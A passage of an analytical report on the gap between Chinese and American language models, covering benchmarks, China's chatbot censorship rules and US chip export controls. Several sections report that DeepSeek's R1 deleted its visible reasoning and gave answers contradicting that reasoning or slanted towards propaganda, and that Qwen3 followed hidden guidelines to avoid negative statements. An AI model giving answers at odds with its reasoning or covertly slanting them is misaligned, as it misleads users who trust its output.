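Seven of the Chinese models scored between 55 and 61 percent on the multiple-choice questions, but their results on the open-ended questions varied more widely. ChatGLM2-6B, a small member of the family that had topped C-Eval, lost to ChatGPT almost two-thirds of the time. Ernie Bot came second among the Chinese models, but its score fell from 57 percent on opening questions to 42 percent on follow-ups.

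One obvious weakness is that GPT-4 graded all the answers, including its own. Xu and colleagues asked people to rate a sample of the same answers and found a correlation of about 80 percent between the two sets of scores. That supports the ranking of the other models, but GPT-4 may still have scored its own answers too highly, because a grader can favour one model and still rank the rest sensibly. On the multiple-choice questions, which needed no grader, GPT-4 led MiniMax by 10 points instead of 37. GPT-4 was clearly ahead, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the method.

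Xu and colleagues also collected 9,900 votes from Chinese users who compared two anonymous chatbots. MiniMax won or tied 86.7 percent of its comparisons, slightly more than Claude-instant's 86.0 percent. This was the most natural of the three tests, but it included neither GPT-4 nor Ernie Bot. The researchers had too little access to Ernie Bot to include it.

C-Eval and SuperCLUE both tested models in Chinese, which should have favoured Chinese developers, so GPT-4's lead may well have been larger in English. But the tests cast doubt on any claim that Chinese labs were years behind ChatGPT itself. By July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, MiniMax was giving Chinese answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as ChatGPT's more than half the time.

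### Baidu's October claim and ChinaTalk's tests

On 17 October Li unveiled Ernie 4.0 at Baidu's annual conference and claimed that it was in no way inferior to GPT-4. Lim (2023) reported in *Baidu reveals expectations-beating earnings and touts its new ChatGPT-like AI models* that Baidu was by then trying to secure its early lead in the Chinese market.

Within weeks, L-Squared, a pseudonymous writer, and Irene Zhang, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, ran a small independent test of the claim. *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test*, published in ChinaTalk, compared Ernie 4.0, ChatGLM2 and GPT-4 with Kimi, a chatbot from Moonshot AI, a start-up founded that April. Between 2 and 15 November, the pair gave each chatbot two prompts for each of five office tasks: editing English, brainstorming, summarising, writing Chinese and finding information online.

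Ernie 4.0 did badly in the tests. It accepted only 2,000 characters at a time, so the testers had to split an English passage of under 500 words into three pieces for editing. When asked to summarise a podcast about development in Kenya, it described a comparison of the economies of North and South Tasmania, although the transcript mentioned Kenya 34 times and Tasmania only once. When the testers asked for its sources, it explained how to use a search engine and suggested Google, which China blocks, before Baidu.

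Kimi did much better. It accepted about 200,000 characters, eight times as many as the version of GPT-4 that L-Squared and Zhang compared it with, and it answered questions about the middle of a 9,000-word transcript well. They preferred GPT-4 for editing English, and GPT-4 discussed Taiwan far more readily than Kimi did. They found the two comparable on the other four tasks and concluded that Kimi cast doubt on Toner, Xiao and Ding's June claim that Chinese models were years behind.

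They also acknowledged that their method was "far from rigorous". They used only ten main prompts and graded the answers themselves. They did not test programming, mathematics or logic, where GPT-4's lead had been especially large in July. On SuperCLUE's open-ended programming questions, GPT-4 had scored 98 percent and the best Chinese model, Ernie Bot, 53 percent. Kimi's results show that a Chinese start-up could build a good office assistant within seven months of its founding, but they do not show that Kimi had matched GPT-4 more broadly.

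Ernie 4.0 did better in larger tests over the next few months, but the results did not support Li's claim. In January 2024 the Shanghai AI Lab placed it, Zhipu's GLM-4 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max just below GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's updated model of November 2023. Liu (2024) reported in *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning* that the Chinese models were competitive in knowledge and language but weaker in complex reasoning. Le described a Tsinghua test of 14 models in which foreign models were also ahead overall, while Chinese ones were better at Chinese-language tasks. The top two Chinese models in that test were Ernie 4.0 and GLM-4, whose developer, Zhipu, was founded by a Tsinghua professor.

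### Open-weight models and the Llama dispute

Chinese labs were also publishing models that outsiders could download and examine. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes how many of them uploaded their models to Hugging Face, an American site for sharing AI models that China blocks, to gain international exposure and help from other developers. In November 2023, Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI published the 34-billion-parameter Yi-34B. At the end of the month, Alibaba released a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and DeepSeek, then a little-known lab, released a 67-billion-parameter model.

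The American company Meta had published its open-weight model Llama 2 in July. DeepSeek reported that its own model beat the largest version of Llama 2, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* (2024) summarises SuperCLUE's results of April 2024, in which some Chinese open-weight models from the autumn of 2023 had also passed the Llama 2 series to some extent, though Meta's new Llama 3 was in the lead. GPT-4 was much better than Llama 2, so these results did not put China level with the American frontier, but they did suggest that its open-weight models were only months behind American ones.

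Yi-34B soon became better known for a dispute about credit. Outside developers noticed that it had the same architecture as Meta's Llama, with two components renamed. L-Squared and Zhang mention that 01.AI at first failed to credit Meta properly. The company called the renaming an oversight, restored the original names and said it had trained the model from scratch. Critics still took the episode as proof that Chinese AI depended on American work.

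The strength of that evidence depends on what 01.AI had borrowed. A model's architecture is its design, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how they are connected. Meta had published Llama's architecture for others to use, and had itself drawn on earlier papers, including one from 2021 in which researchers at a Chinese company introduced a method of representing word order. The expensive part of a model is its trained parameters, and 01.AI said those were its own.

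Other Chinese developers had relied on Llama much more directly, taking Meta's trained parameters and training them further on Chinese text. Other Chinese models scored higher than these. On C-Eval, Chinese-LLaMA-13B scored 29.6, compared with 44.0 for GLM-130B, which Tsinghua had finished before Llama existed. On SuperCLUE's open-ended questions in July, the Llama-based Ziya-13B scored 22.0 and MiniMax scored 57.9. Part of the difference is due to the small size of the Llama-based models, but the results do not fit the idea that Chinese labs could only compete by adapting American models.

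01.AI followed Meta's design choices in Yi-34B and was careless about saying so. Such borrowing suggests that Chinese labs could keep up, although critics cited it as evidence that they were falling further behind. A lab that can adopt a published design saves months of experiments, so followers should find it easier to keep up as long as American companies keep publishing.

### Did any test show the gap growing?

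SuperCLUE comes closest to a series of results over time, because its developers updated it regularly and kept including OpenAI's models. The first row below comes from CLUE, the second from L-Squared and Zhang, and the third from ChinAI.

| SuperCLUE round | Chinese model | Compared with GPT-3.5 | Compared with the original GPT-4 | Compared with OpenAI's best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | SparkDesk | 13 behind | 23 behind | 23 behind |
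| October 2023 | Kimi | about 1 ahead | about 3 behind | 17 behind |
| April 2024 | Ernie 4.0 and Baichuan3 | not given | not given | more than 4 behind |

Kimi's score in the October row is an inference. L-Squared and Zhang wrote that GPT-4 was 17 points ahead of Kimi, but they gave GPT-4 a score of 75 and GPT-4 Turbo 89. The 17-point lead almost certainly refers to GPT-4 Turbo, which puts Kimi at about 72, close to GPT-3.5's 71.

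The drop from 23 points to 4 does not show a steady narrowing, because the questions and scoring changed between rounds. In July the same two models were 10 points apart on one format and 37 on another. L-Squared and Zhang also complained that SuperCLUE's method was not transparent and that, contrary to their experience, a November ranking put Ernie ahead of GPT-4 in one category. The order of the models is more informative than the size of the gaps. In May the best Chinese model was well behind GPT-3.5, and by the autumn at least one had caught up with it.

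GPT-4 Turbo, released in November, is the nearest thing to evidence of a widening gap in 2023. It scored 14 points more than the original GPT-4, which increased Kimi's deficit from about 3 points to 17. But a gap measured just after the leader's new release will always look large, and later rounds did not show Chinese models staying that far behind. Table.Media (2024) reported that Ernie was close behind GPT-4 in the February 2024 results, and judged that Chinese developers were progressing much faster than American ones at handling Chinese.

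So no test series from 2023 supports the claim that the gap was growing. If Kimi's score is roughly right, the backward-looking lag behind ChatGPT was about a year in Chinese, shorter than the one and a half to two years Ding had estimated for GPT-3. By the end of 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release, no Chinese model had convincingly matched it.

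## China's chatbot rules and the censorship argument

Censorship was one of the most common reasons for expecting the gap to grow, and Toner, Xiao and Ding cited it in their June essay. Chinese developers are responsible for their models' output, but a language model generates each answer anew, so they cannot read the answers in advance as a newspaper editor would. Many observers doubted that developers could satisfy the government and still build a rival to ChatGPT.

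Those doubts grew on 11 April 2023, when the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code. The final version, published in July, was much easier to comply with, but a good deal of the 2023 commentary was about the draft.

### From the draft to the final rules

Huang, Toner and colleagues translated the draft into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has a translation of the final rules, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The main clauses of the two versions compare as follows.

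| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Accuracy of outputs | Outputs must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to make data more so |
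| Political content | Outputs must reflect "socialist core values" | Providers and users must uphold them |
| Security assessment and filing | All services, before they open to the public | Services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation |
| Forbidden outputs | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
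| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No separate fine, but officials can suspend the service |

The changes to the accuracy clauses look small but were probably the most important for developers. Language models cannot reliably check whether their output is true, so no company in any country could have guaranteed true outputs. Nor could a company have vouched for every page in a training set the size of a large part of the web. But it can show that it has taken steps to improve accuracy.

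The final text also narrowed the rules' scope. A company or university can develop and use a model without following the rules as long as it does not offer the model to the public in mainland China. A lab could therefore experiment freely and apply for approval only when it had something to launch. The exemption is more limited for a company that plans a public chatbot, because the data rules also cover the pre-training of any model behind a public service.

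The CAC barely loosened the political rules. The final version kept "socialist core values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony, and the bans on inciting subversion or separatism. It added a ban on content that harms the nation's image and an instruction for regulators to act against foreign services that broke Chinese rules. The narrower wording on security assessments did not help chatbot companies much either, since a chatbot that talks to millions of people on any subject is very likely to count as having "public opinion properties".

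Ding had predicted most of this in his June 2023 interview. He pointed out that Chinese regulators often softened their drafts, as they had with rules on storing data inside China, and he expected them to soften the training-data requirements too. He thought the duty to control politically sensitive outputs would stay.

Singer and Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), attribute the retreat partly to lobbying. Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes, and Baidu and other companies quietly asked for similar ones. The government was also receptive because ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, and because the economy was weak, with youth unemployment reaching 21.3 percent in June 2023. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the final rules directly after the CAC, which Singer and Sheehan read as a sign of the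 commission's growing influence over AI policy.

People who predicted in 2023 that censorship would keep China behind often assumed the rules were fixed, but according to this account, Chinese officials loosened them because China was behind.

### Four ways censorship might have held China back

The censorship argument included several claims about how censorship would hurt Chinese models, the most serious of which concerned training data. In DigiChina's collection of expert reactions to the draft, *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Toner wrote that Chinese groups would most likely struggle to assemble data sets large enough to keep pace. She acknowledged that the rules might instead push them to build better tools for filtering data.

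The economist Stephen Roach went further in the South China Morning Post, arguing in *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy* that state censorship would leave China with "small language models". As a rough measure of the problem, he cited Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom. It had given China 2 out of 35 for freedom of online content, against an average of 20 across the 70 countries it surveyed. But this rating describes what people in China can read and post, and engineers collecting training data do not face the same limits as ordinary users. Chinese developers could also use foreign text to make up for missing Chinese text.

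Other observers worried about refusals. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, wrote in the same DigiChina collection that blocking forbidden words would not work because a language model can express an idea in countless ways. Developers would have to train their models to avoid sensitive subjects, and if they overdid it, the answers would become predictable and dull.

Another concern was delay, since security assessments and the preparation for them take time. Three days after the draft appeared, Irene Zhang wrote in *China's New AI Regulations* (2023) that censorship might leave China "a pace behind the West". She also reported that many Chinese lawyers doubted the CAC could enforce the rules as written.

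Ding suggested in June that companies might give up on the public and sell to businesses instead, reasoning that a tool used inside a company would not influence public opinion. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University similarly expected Chinese developers to favour narrow products, such as voice assistants in cars and household appliances, because people rarely ask such products about politics.

These claims describe restrictions that could weaken the underlying model's reasoning, programming or writing, or make the product less useful, later to launch or harder to sell even if the model is just as good. Only the shortage of data directly harms the model. Refusals and delays mainly affect products, although a company that launches late earns less and learns less from its users, which could slow its next model. Forecasts about which country would have the best models depended on harm to the models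 themselves, but much of the evidence for the censorship argument was about products.

### How developers censor a chatbot

Chinese developers can control a chatbot when they choose its training data, when they fine-tune the model and while the public is using it. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, describes this process through a draft national standard from May 2024, which largely repeated TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from February 2024. The standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination and commercial violations, but the strictest tests are for political content.

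Developers begin with the training data. They check a source before collecting from it, remove unwanted material with keyword lists, automatic classifiers and human reviewers, and then check samples of what remains. They must also record where each part of the data came from. People in the Chinese industry call this approach "safe in, safe out", on the theory that a model will not produce material that was not in its training data.

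Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. They use RLHF and similar methods to steer it towards approved answers to sensitive questions, much as OpenAI stops ChatGPT from making racist remarks. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek had twenty people write test questions on various safety topics and vary the phrasing so that users could not easily trick the model.

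The last layer is software outside the model that scans the user's question and the chatbot's answer for forbidden words or subjects, then blocks the exchange or ends the conversation. Companies had to cut off users who asked improper questions three times in a row or five times in a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024).

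Before launch, developers test the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model has to refuse more than 95 percent of those it is supposed to refuse. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and aim for 97 percent, because provincial regulators often require more than the standard. The Cyberspace Administration of China then runs its own tests.

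Regulators also limit how often a chatbot can refuse to answer. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times report that models should reject no more than 5 percent of the questions they receive in the safety tests. This is consistent with the 95 percent rule only if the cap applies to questions that a model is allowed to answer. The cap prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

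Of the three layers, data filtering could most directly lower a model's general ability, because a model cannot learn from text its developer has removed. How much ability it loses depends on what the filters remove. Deleting criticism of the Communist Party removes some history, law and journalism but hardly any mathematics or computer code. Fine-tuning could also reduce ability somewhat if it teaches a model to evade harmless questions that resemble sensitive ones. Filters outside the model do not affect its abilities, even if they irritate users.

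In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba asked regulators for a more open attitude to training data and suggested placing more restrictions on outputs instead. It evidently considered output controls the less burdensome form of censorship.

### Whether labs ran short of data

Alibaba's request is good evidence that the data rules were a burden, but weaker evidence that they kept useful text out of Chinese models, because the rules are hard to enforce. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on tracing data and respecting copyright were hard to enforce. L-Squared, the Beijing technology worker who helped test Kimi, thought companies could train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators.

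The rules later became more formal but not much easier to check from outside. China finalised a separate standard for training data in April 2025, but its American translators could find no public copy of the full final text (Standardization Administration of China, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*). The general safety standard took effect that November (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). A month later, researchers at Georgetown University's CSET wrote in *Translation Snapshot* (2025) that it was unclear how far companies would follow such standards in their rush to build new models.

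The models' answers also suggest that developers had not removed everything sensitive from the training data. In early 2024 ChinaTalk's Nancy Yu put political questions to 01.AI's model Yi on Hugging Face. Its answers described free speech, including the right to criticise officials, as a fundamental human right. Yi would probably not have answered this way if 01.AI had filtered its training data down to the Party's view of the world.

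In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that users of DeepSeek's own app watched R1 work through a sensitive question, stop, delete its reasoning and decline to answer. The model had evidently learned enough about the subject to discuss it. ChinaFile also reports that people who ran R1 on their own computers avoided much of the censorship, though some bias remained in the model itself.

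Filtering may still have made Chinese models somewhat worse, since a lab could have kept some political text and discarded other material that would have helped. But any harm was smaller than forecast. Roach's forecast required a loss large enough to make Chinese models small, and Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford University, predicted that censorship would keep them from approaching ChatGPT's level. Chinese models had already matched ChatGPT on some Chinese-language tests in 2023, and by 2025 Singer and Sheehan placed them at the global frontier.

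### What refusals and propaganda cost

ChinaTalk's comparison came closest to isolating the effect of censorship on answers. Yu tested Yi, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and a model from the start-up Baichuan on Hugging Face, where developers apply fewer controls. For every model except Yi, she also tested the version for users in China. She asked each model to agree or disagree with seven political statements and to answer four open-ended questions, such as whether China has the rule of law.

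The less censored versions gave more substantial answers to politically sensitive questions. When asked about the rule of law, the Hugging Face version of Qwen answered competently. The Chinese version followed the official line but lapsed into nonsense, including the phrases "the rule of Frosty" and "tomato trade". When Yu asked for an imaginary speech by Donald Trump about China, DeepSeek's official site and both versions of Baichuan refused. But all four models gave sensible criticisms of China's semiconductor policy. Yu concluded that the leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship.

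Yu's test was small and almost entirely political, so it could not show whether censorship affected programming or mathematics. The two versions of each model may also have differed in ways other than the controls, and some answers changed when Yu repeated the question. The comparison is decent evidence that the controls hurt performance on political subjects, but it provides little evidence about their effect on other subjects.

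Later research found problems beyond outright refusal. Researchers at the University of Southern California gave R1 more than 600 questions that Beijing would consider sensitive, ChinaFile reports. R1 gave no answer to fewer than 2 percent of them. In over 11 percent of cases, though, its final answer did not match its own reasoning or did not address the question, and some answers were propaganda. Slanted answers may well be harder for users to notice than refusals, because they are fluent and can seem neutral.

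Alibaba's Qwen3 showed a similar slant. Researchers at the China Media Project, an independent group based in the United States, got the model to list its guidelines for answering a question about China's international reputation. The guidelines included focusing on China's achievements and avoiding negative statements.

Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on free expression at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that because censorship changes what a model learns, such distortions could spread to subjects unrelated to politics and make the model less reliable in general. This is the best argument that censorship weakens models in hidden ways, and it is possible in principle. But the documented errors are overwhelmingly political, such as DeepSeek's false statement that the United States has acknowledged Beijing's sovereignty over Taiwan. A proper test of Wang's argument would train two copies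 of the same model, one with political controls and one without, and compare them on ordinary tasks.

### Approvals and delays

The interim measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and the first approved chatbots opened to the public sixteen days later. *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (Fan, 2023) names eight developers: Baidu, ByteDance, Baichuan, SenseTime, Zhipu, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Lab. According to TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023), some reports gave a total of eleven because Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek were also preparing public launches.

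By then Baidu had limited Ernie Bot to invited users for five and a half months. In *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, the think tank MERICS blamed heavy regulation for China's late start. That is at most part of the explanation. The CAC had not yet published its draft when Baidu gave its unconvincing presentation in March. The approval system can account for some of the wait between March and August, but not for why there was no Chinese rival when ChatGPT appeared.

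Approvals then accelerated. ChinaTalk counted 40 models and applications by early 2024, and MERICS counted 117 models later that year. The total reached 748 services by the end of 2025, including 446 approved that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that draw directly on approved models had registered with local regulators.

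These figures imply about 37 approvals a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that censorship would keep chatbots away from the Chinese public. The figures include services of every size, so they do not measure the quality of Chinese models, and they do not show how long each applicant waited.

The process could still be slow for an individual company. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that officials had come to its office for the audit. The company failed the first time without learning exactly why, consulted its peers and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. The Wall Street Journal reported that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer.

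Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* cited these reports to suggest that China's political controls could do more than American chip restrictions to tip the AI race towards the United States, since time and computing power spent on them could not go into better models. The reports were credible about the burden, but they relied largely on people's descriptions of the approval process and did not measure its effect on the models. Writing test questions is tedious, but it takes far less computing power than training a large model, and a lab can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one. DeepSeek released R1 six months after the articles appeared.

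The burden remains. Under the draft standard, developers must repeat the whole assessment after an important update, and Bit Wise found little guidance on what counts as important. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Singer contrasted the testing the law requires of Alibaba before a launch with what it requires of OpenAI. Chinese companies have to spend time and staff on these assessments, and American companies do not.

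### The public market and users abroad

The predicted retreat to business customers did not happen on any large scale. All the developers in the first group of approvals released their chatbots to the public right away. By August 2025, 22 of the 50 generative AI phone apps with the most monthly users were Chinese, according to figures from the venture capital firm a16z that ChinaFile cites. People outside China were the main users of 19 of the 22. Ding was right that the duty to censor outputs would survive, but he overestimated how much it would discourage companies from building chatbots.

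He also said in June 2023 that Chinese companies could not yet benefit from open-source development, in which outsiders help to improve and spread a model. Within months, several were publishing open-weight models. This avoided some of the harm censorship did to their products, because a foreign company that downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it. Within weeks of R1's release, the American AI company Perplexity released a version that it said was free of political censorship and pro-Beijing bias.

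Some foreign companies tried and failed to remove the bias from DeepSeek's model, and others did not try, according to research summarised in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. A model can therefore keep its political settings even after a foreign company adapts it.

Many foreign users do not seem to mind the censorship. Carl Franzen, the executive editor of VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that companies mostly use such models to answer questions like where a customer's order is, and seldom questions about Taiwan. In the second half of 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu, by then known abroad as Z.ai, were consistently among the ten most used developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

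Most of OpenRouter's customers choose and switch models themselves, so its rankings probably overstate how popular Chinese models are with ordinary companies. Ramp, a financial services firm with more than 50,000 American business customers, estimated that only 0.1 percent of US businesses subscribed to DeepSeek, a figure that excludes anyone who downloaded the model for free. Ramp's economist said that some companies had tried DeepSeek and then moved to cheap, capable American models, and governments that banned DeepSeek from official devices mostly cited the security of user data, so the obstacle in both cases was something other than censorship.

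## The chip export controls and the prediction that they would widen the gap

American restrictions on chips were the other main reason to expect Chinese models to fall further behind. The argument was that Chinese companies could not train the best models without access to the best AI chips. For the first year of the restrictions, though, they could still legally buy chips nearly as useful as the banned ones, so the models of 2023 were a poor test of the argument.

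### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The bureau wanted to limit China's ability to obtain these chips and to develop AI for military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The chip controls also applied to foreign factories that used American technology. This was essential because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the AI chips that Nvidia designs in the United States. From 21 October, anyone selling a covered chip to China needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse.

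The rule covered a chip only if it met both a processing threshold and an interconnect threshold. The processing score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked with. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Interconnect is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and the threshold was 600 gigabytes a second. Officials had evidently set both thresholds with Nvidia's A100 in mind, then the standard chip for training AI, which scores 4,992 and exchanges 600 gigabytes a second.

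Interconnect speed matters because chips training a large language model together constantly exchange partial results and sit idle when the exchange is slow. Fortune (2023) explained that the White House targeted fast connections because they make chips suitable for data centres and supercomputers. The controls covered only chips that had both high processing power and fast connections, which also spared powerful chips for gaming computers.

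Nvidia could also comply with the rule easily. The company had disclosed in August 2022 that new American restrictions put $400 million of quarterly sales to China at risk. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers a new chip, the A800 (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls*, 2022). The A800 was an A100 with its interconnect cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second (Silicon UK, *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*).

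In March 2023 Nvidia also modified its newest chip, the H100, for export to China. A source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters that the Chinese version, the H800, differed mainly in having about half the interconnect speed (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban*, 2023). Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it (South China Morning Post, *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*). The H800's processing score was more than three times the export-control threshold, and for most training it was probably better than the banned A100.

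### What the October 2023 revision closed

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It therefore dropped the interconnect threshold, so the A800 and H800 now needed a licence because of their processing scores alone.

Dropping that threshold did not stop buyers from combining many smaller chips that each scored below 4,800. To prevent this, the bureau added a measure called performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip that scored at least 1,600 then needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. For example, a chip that scored 2,000 and measured 300 square millimetres had a density of 6.7 and needed a licence, while one with the same score that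 measured 800 had a density of 2.5 and did not. For chips in between, exporters had to notify the bureau and give it 25 days to object.

On the day the rule appeared, Tim Fist, then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that designers might get around it by adding unnecessary silicon to a chip to lower its density (CNAS, 2023). *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) reported that Nvidia soon designed three new chips for China. The best known, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold for a chip of its density.

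The table uses Nvidia's specifications for each chip.

| Chip | Processing score | Interconnect (gigabytes a second) | Sale to China under the 2022 rule | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Unrestricted | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | about 400 | Unrestricted | Licence needed |
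| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Unrestricted until 2025 |

The revision also addressed Chinese companies' access to chips outside China. The bureau cited credible reports that these companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated, and to sales in 43 more countries, by the count in MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. But it only asked for comments on possible rules for cloud computing, so a Chinese lab could still rent time on banned chips in a foreign data centre.

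The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023, although the US government applied it to Nvidia's data-centre chips, including the A800 and H800, from 23 October. The rule did not cover the fast memory that AI chips depend on. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that Chinese firms could still buy this memory in massive volumes until the United States restricted it in December 2024.

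### From fewer chips to weaker models

The prediction that the controls would widen the gap relied on a chain of causes. China would have fewer or slower chips, its labs would therefore have less training compute, and their models would be weaker as a result. The amount of compute a lab can put into a model is

*C* = *n* × *s* × *u* × *t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *s* the top speed of each, *u* the share of that speed the lab achieves in practice, and *t* the training time. Export controls reduce *n* and *s*, and slow interconnect reduces *u* because chips spend more time waiting. But a lab can compensate by training for longer or by writing software that keeps its chips busier.

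Companies in China kept the chips they had when the rule took effect, so the country's supply did not fall. MERICS describes Chinese plans to pool domestic chips and stockpiled American ones in a national computing network. Companies could add A800s almost at once and H800s from early 2023. They could also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. Outsiders did not know how many chips arrived by these routes, but each route delayed the predicted shortage.

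The legal chips were also enough for the models that Chinese labs were building in 2023. A lab running 2,048 A800s at 40 percent of their top speed for 90 days would get about 2 × 10^24 operations, more than six times GPT-3's training compute. Alibaba trained its 72-billion-parameter Qwen model of November 2023 on about 3 trillion tokens, which required roughly 1.3 × 10^24 operations. A cluster of this size could have done that in two months. Matching GPT-4's estimated compute in 90 days would require more than 21,000 A800s. The controls were therefore much more likely to hold back an attempt at GPT-4's scale than the models that appeared that year.

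Chip shortages may have led labs to plan smaller projects, since a company that expected trouble buying 20,000 chips had a reason to attempt less. MERICS thought that scarcer chips could make training prohibitively expensive, especially for start-ups. But China added to the problem itself by spreading its chips thinly. At least 79 Chinese foundation models had appeared by May 2023, and Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences complained that this "battle of a hundred" models had scattered the country's computing resources.

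Releasing a model takes further time after a lab gets its chips, because the lab has to assemble a cluster, run trials, train the model and test it. Most of the work on a chatbot released in the spring of 2023 was done before the controls could affect it. The first models that the revised rule could have affected would have come out during 2024, and labs with large stocks of H800s could delay the effect for longer. The weak Chinese models of 2023 therefore came too early to be proof that the controls were working.

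Less compute also does not necessarily lead to weaker models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. A lab with a fixed set of chips can therefore still improve, and it falls behind only if rivals with more chips improve faster. They may well do so, since they can use the same methods.

### What officials and think tanks claimed in 2023

American officials mostly described what they wanted the controls to achieve. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had argued that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough and the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible". At a defence forum on 2 December 2023, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period." She warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to get around the rules and still enable AI, she would control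 the new chip "the very next day", Martin reported.

Later that month she said the aim was to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models", according to The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* (2024). This was more ambitious than the rule's stated aim of denying China AI for military use and surveillance. None of these remarks included evidence that the controls had already weakened a Chinese model.

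The clearest claim that the export controls had already had an effect came from Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 31 May, Kendler (2023) stated that they "already are having an impact". Her evidence was about chipmaking, and she did not mention any effect on language models. China's only maker of lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, had not got far beyond its 90-nanometre equipment, a technology several generations old. (A smaller number of nanometres generally means a more advanced chip.) SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, had removed its 14-nanometre process from the list of services on its website.

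Kendler repeated the passage almost word for word to a House subcommittee on 12 December. The argument was weaker by then, because Huawei had started selling a phone that summer with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The phone showed that a missing line on SMIC's website was a poor guide to what the company could make. MERICS cited Huawei's return to the 5G phone market as a sign that the controls had significant loopholes.

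The CNAS experts were more cautious than the officials. Vivek Chilukuri wrote that the United States could not stop China from developing or obtaining advanced chips, and that the question was how long it could slow China down. Emily Kilcrease welcomed the new rule but noted that it left access to cloud computing unresolved. Bill Drexel expected enforcement to remain difficult. None of them claimed that the controls had already made Chinese models worse.

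MERICS came somewhat closer by describing China's computing resources as scarce and forecasting that separation from the American AI industry would "most certainly hit" China's AI development. But most of the brief is about how Beijing was adapting, and it has no measurements of how much worse any model was.

### The forecast that controls would help Chinese firms

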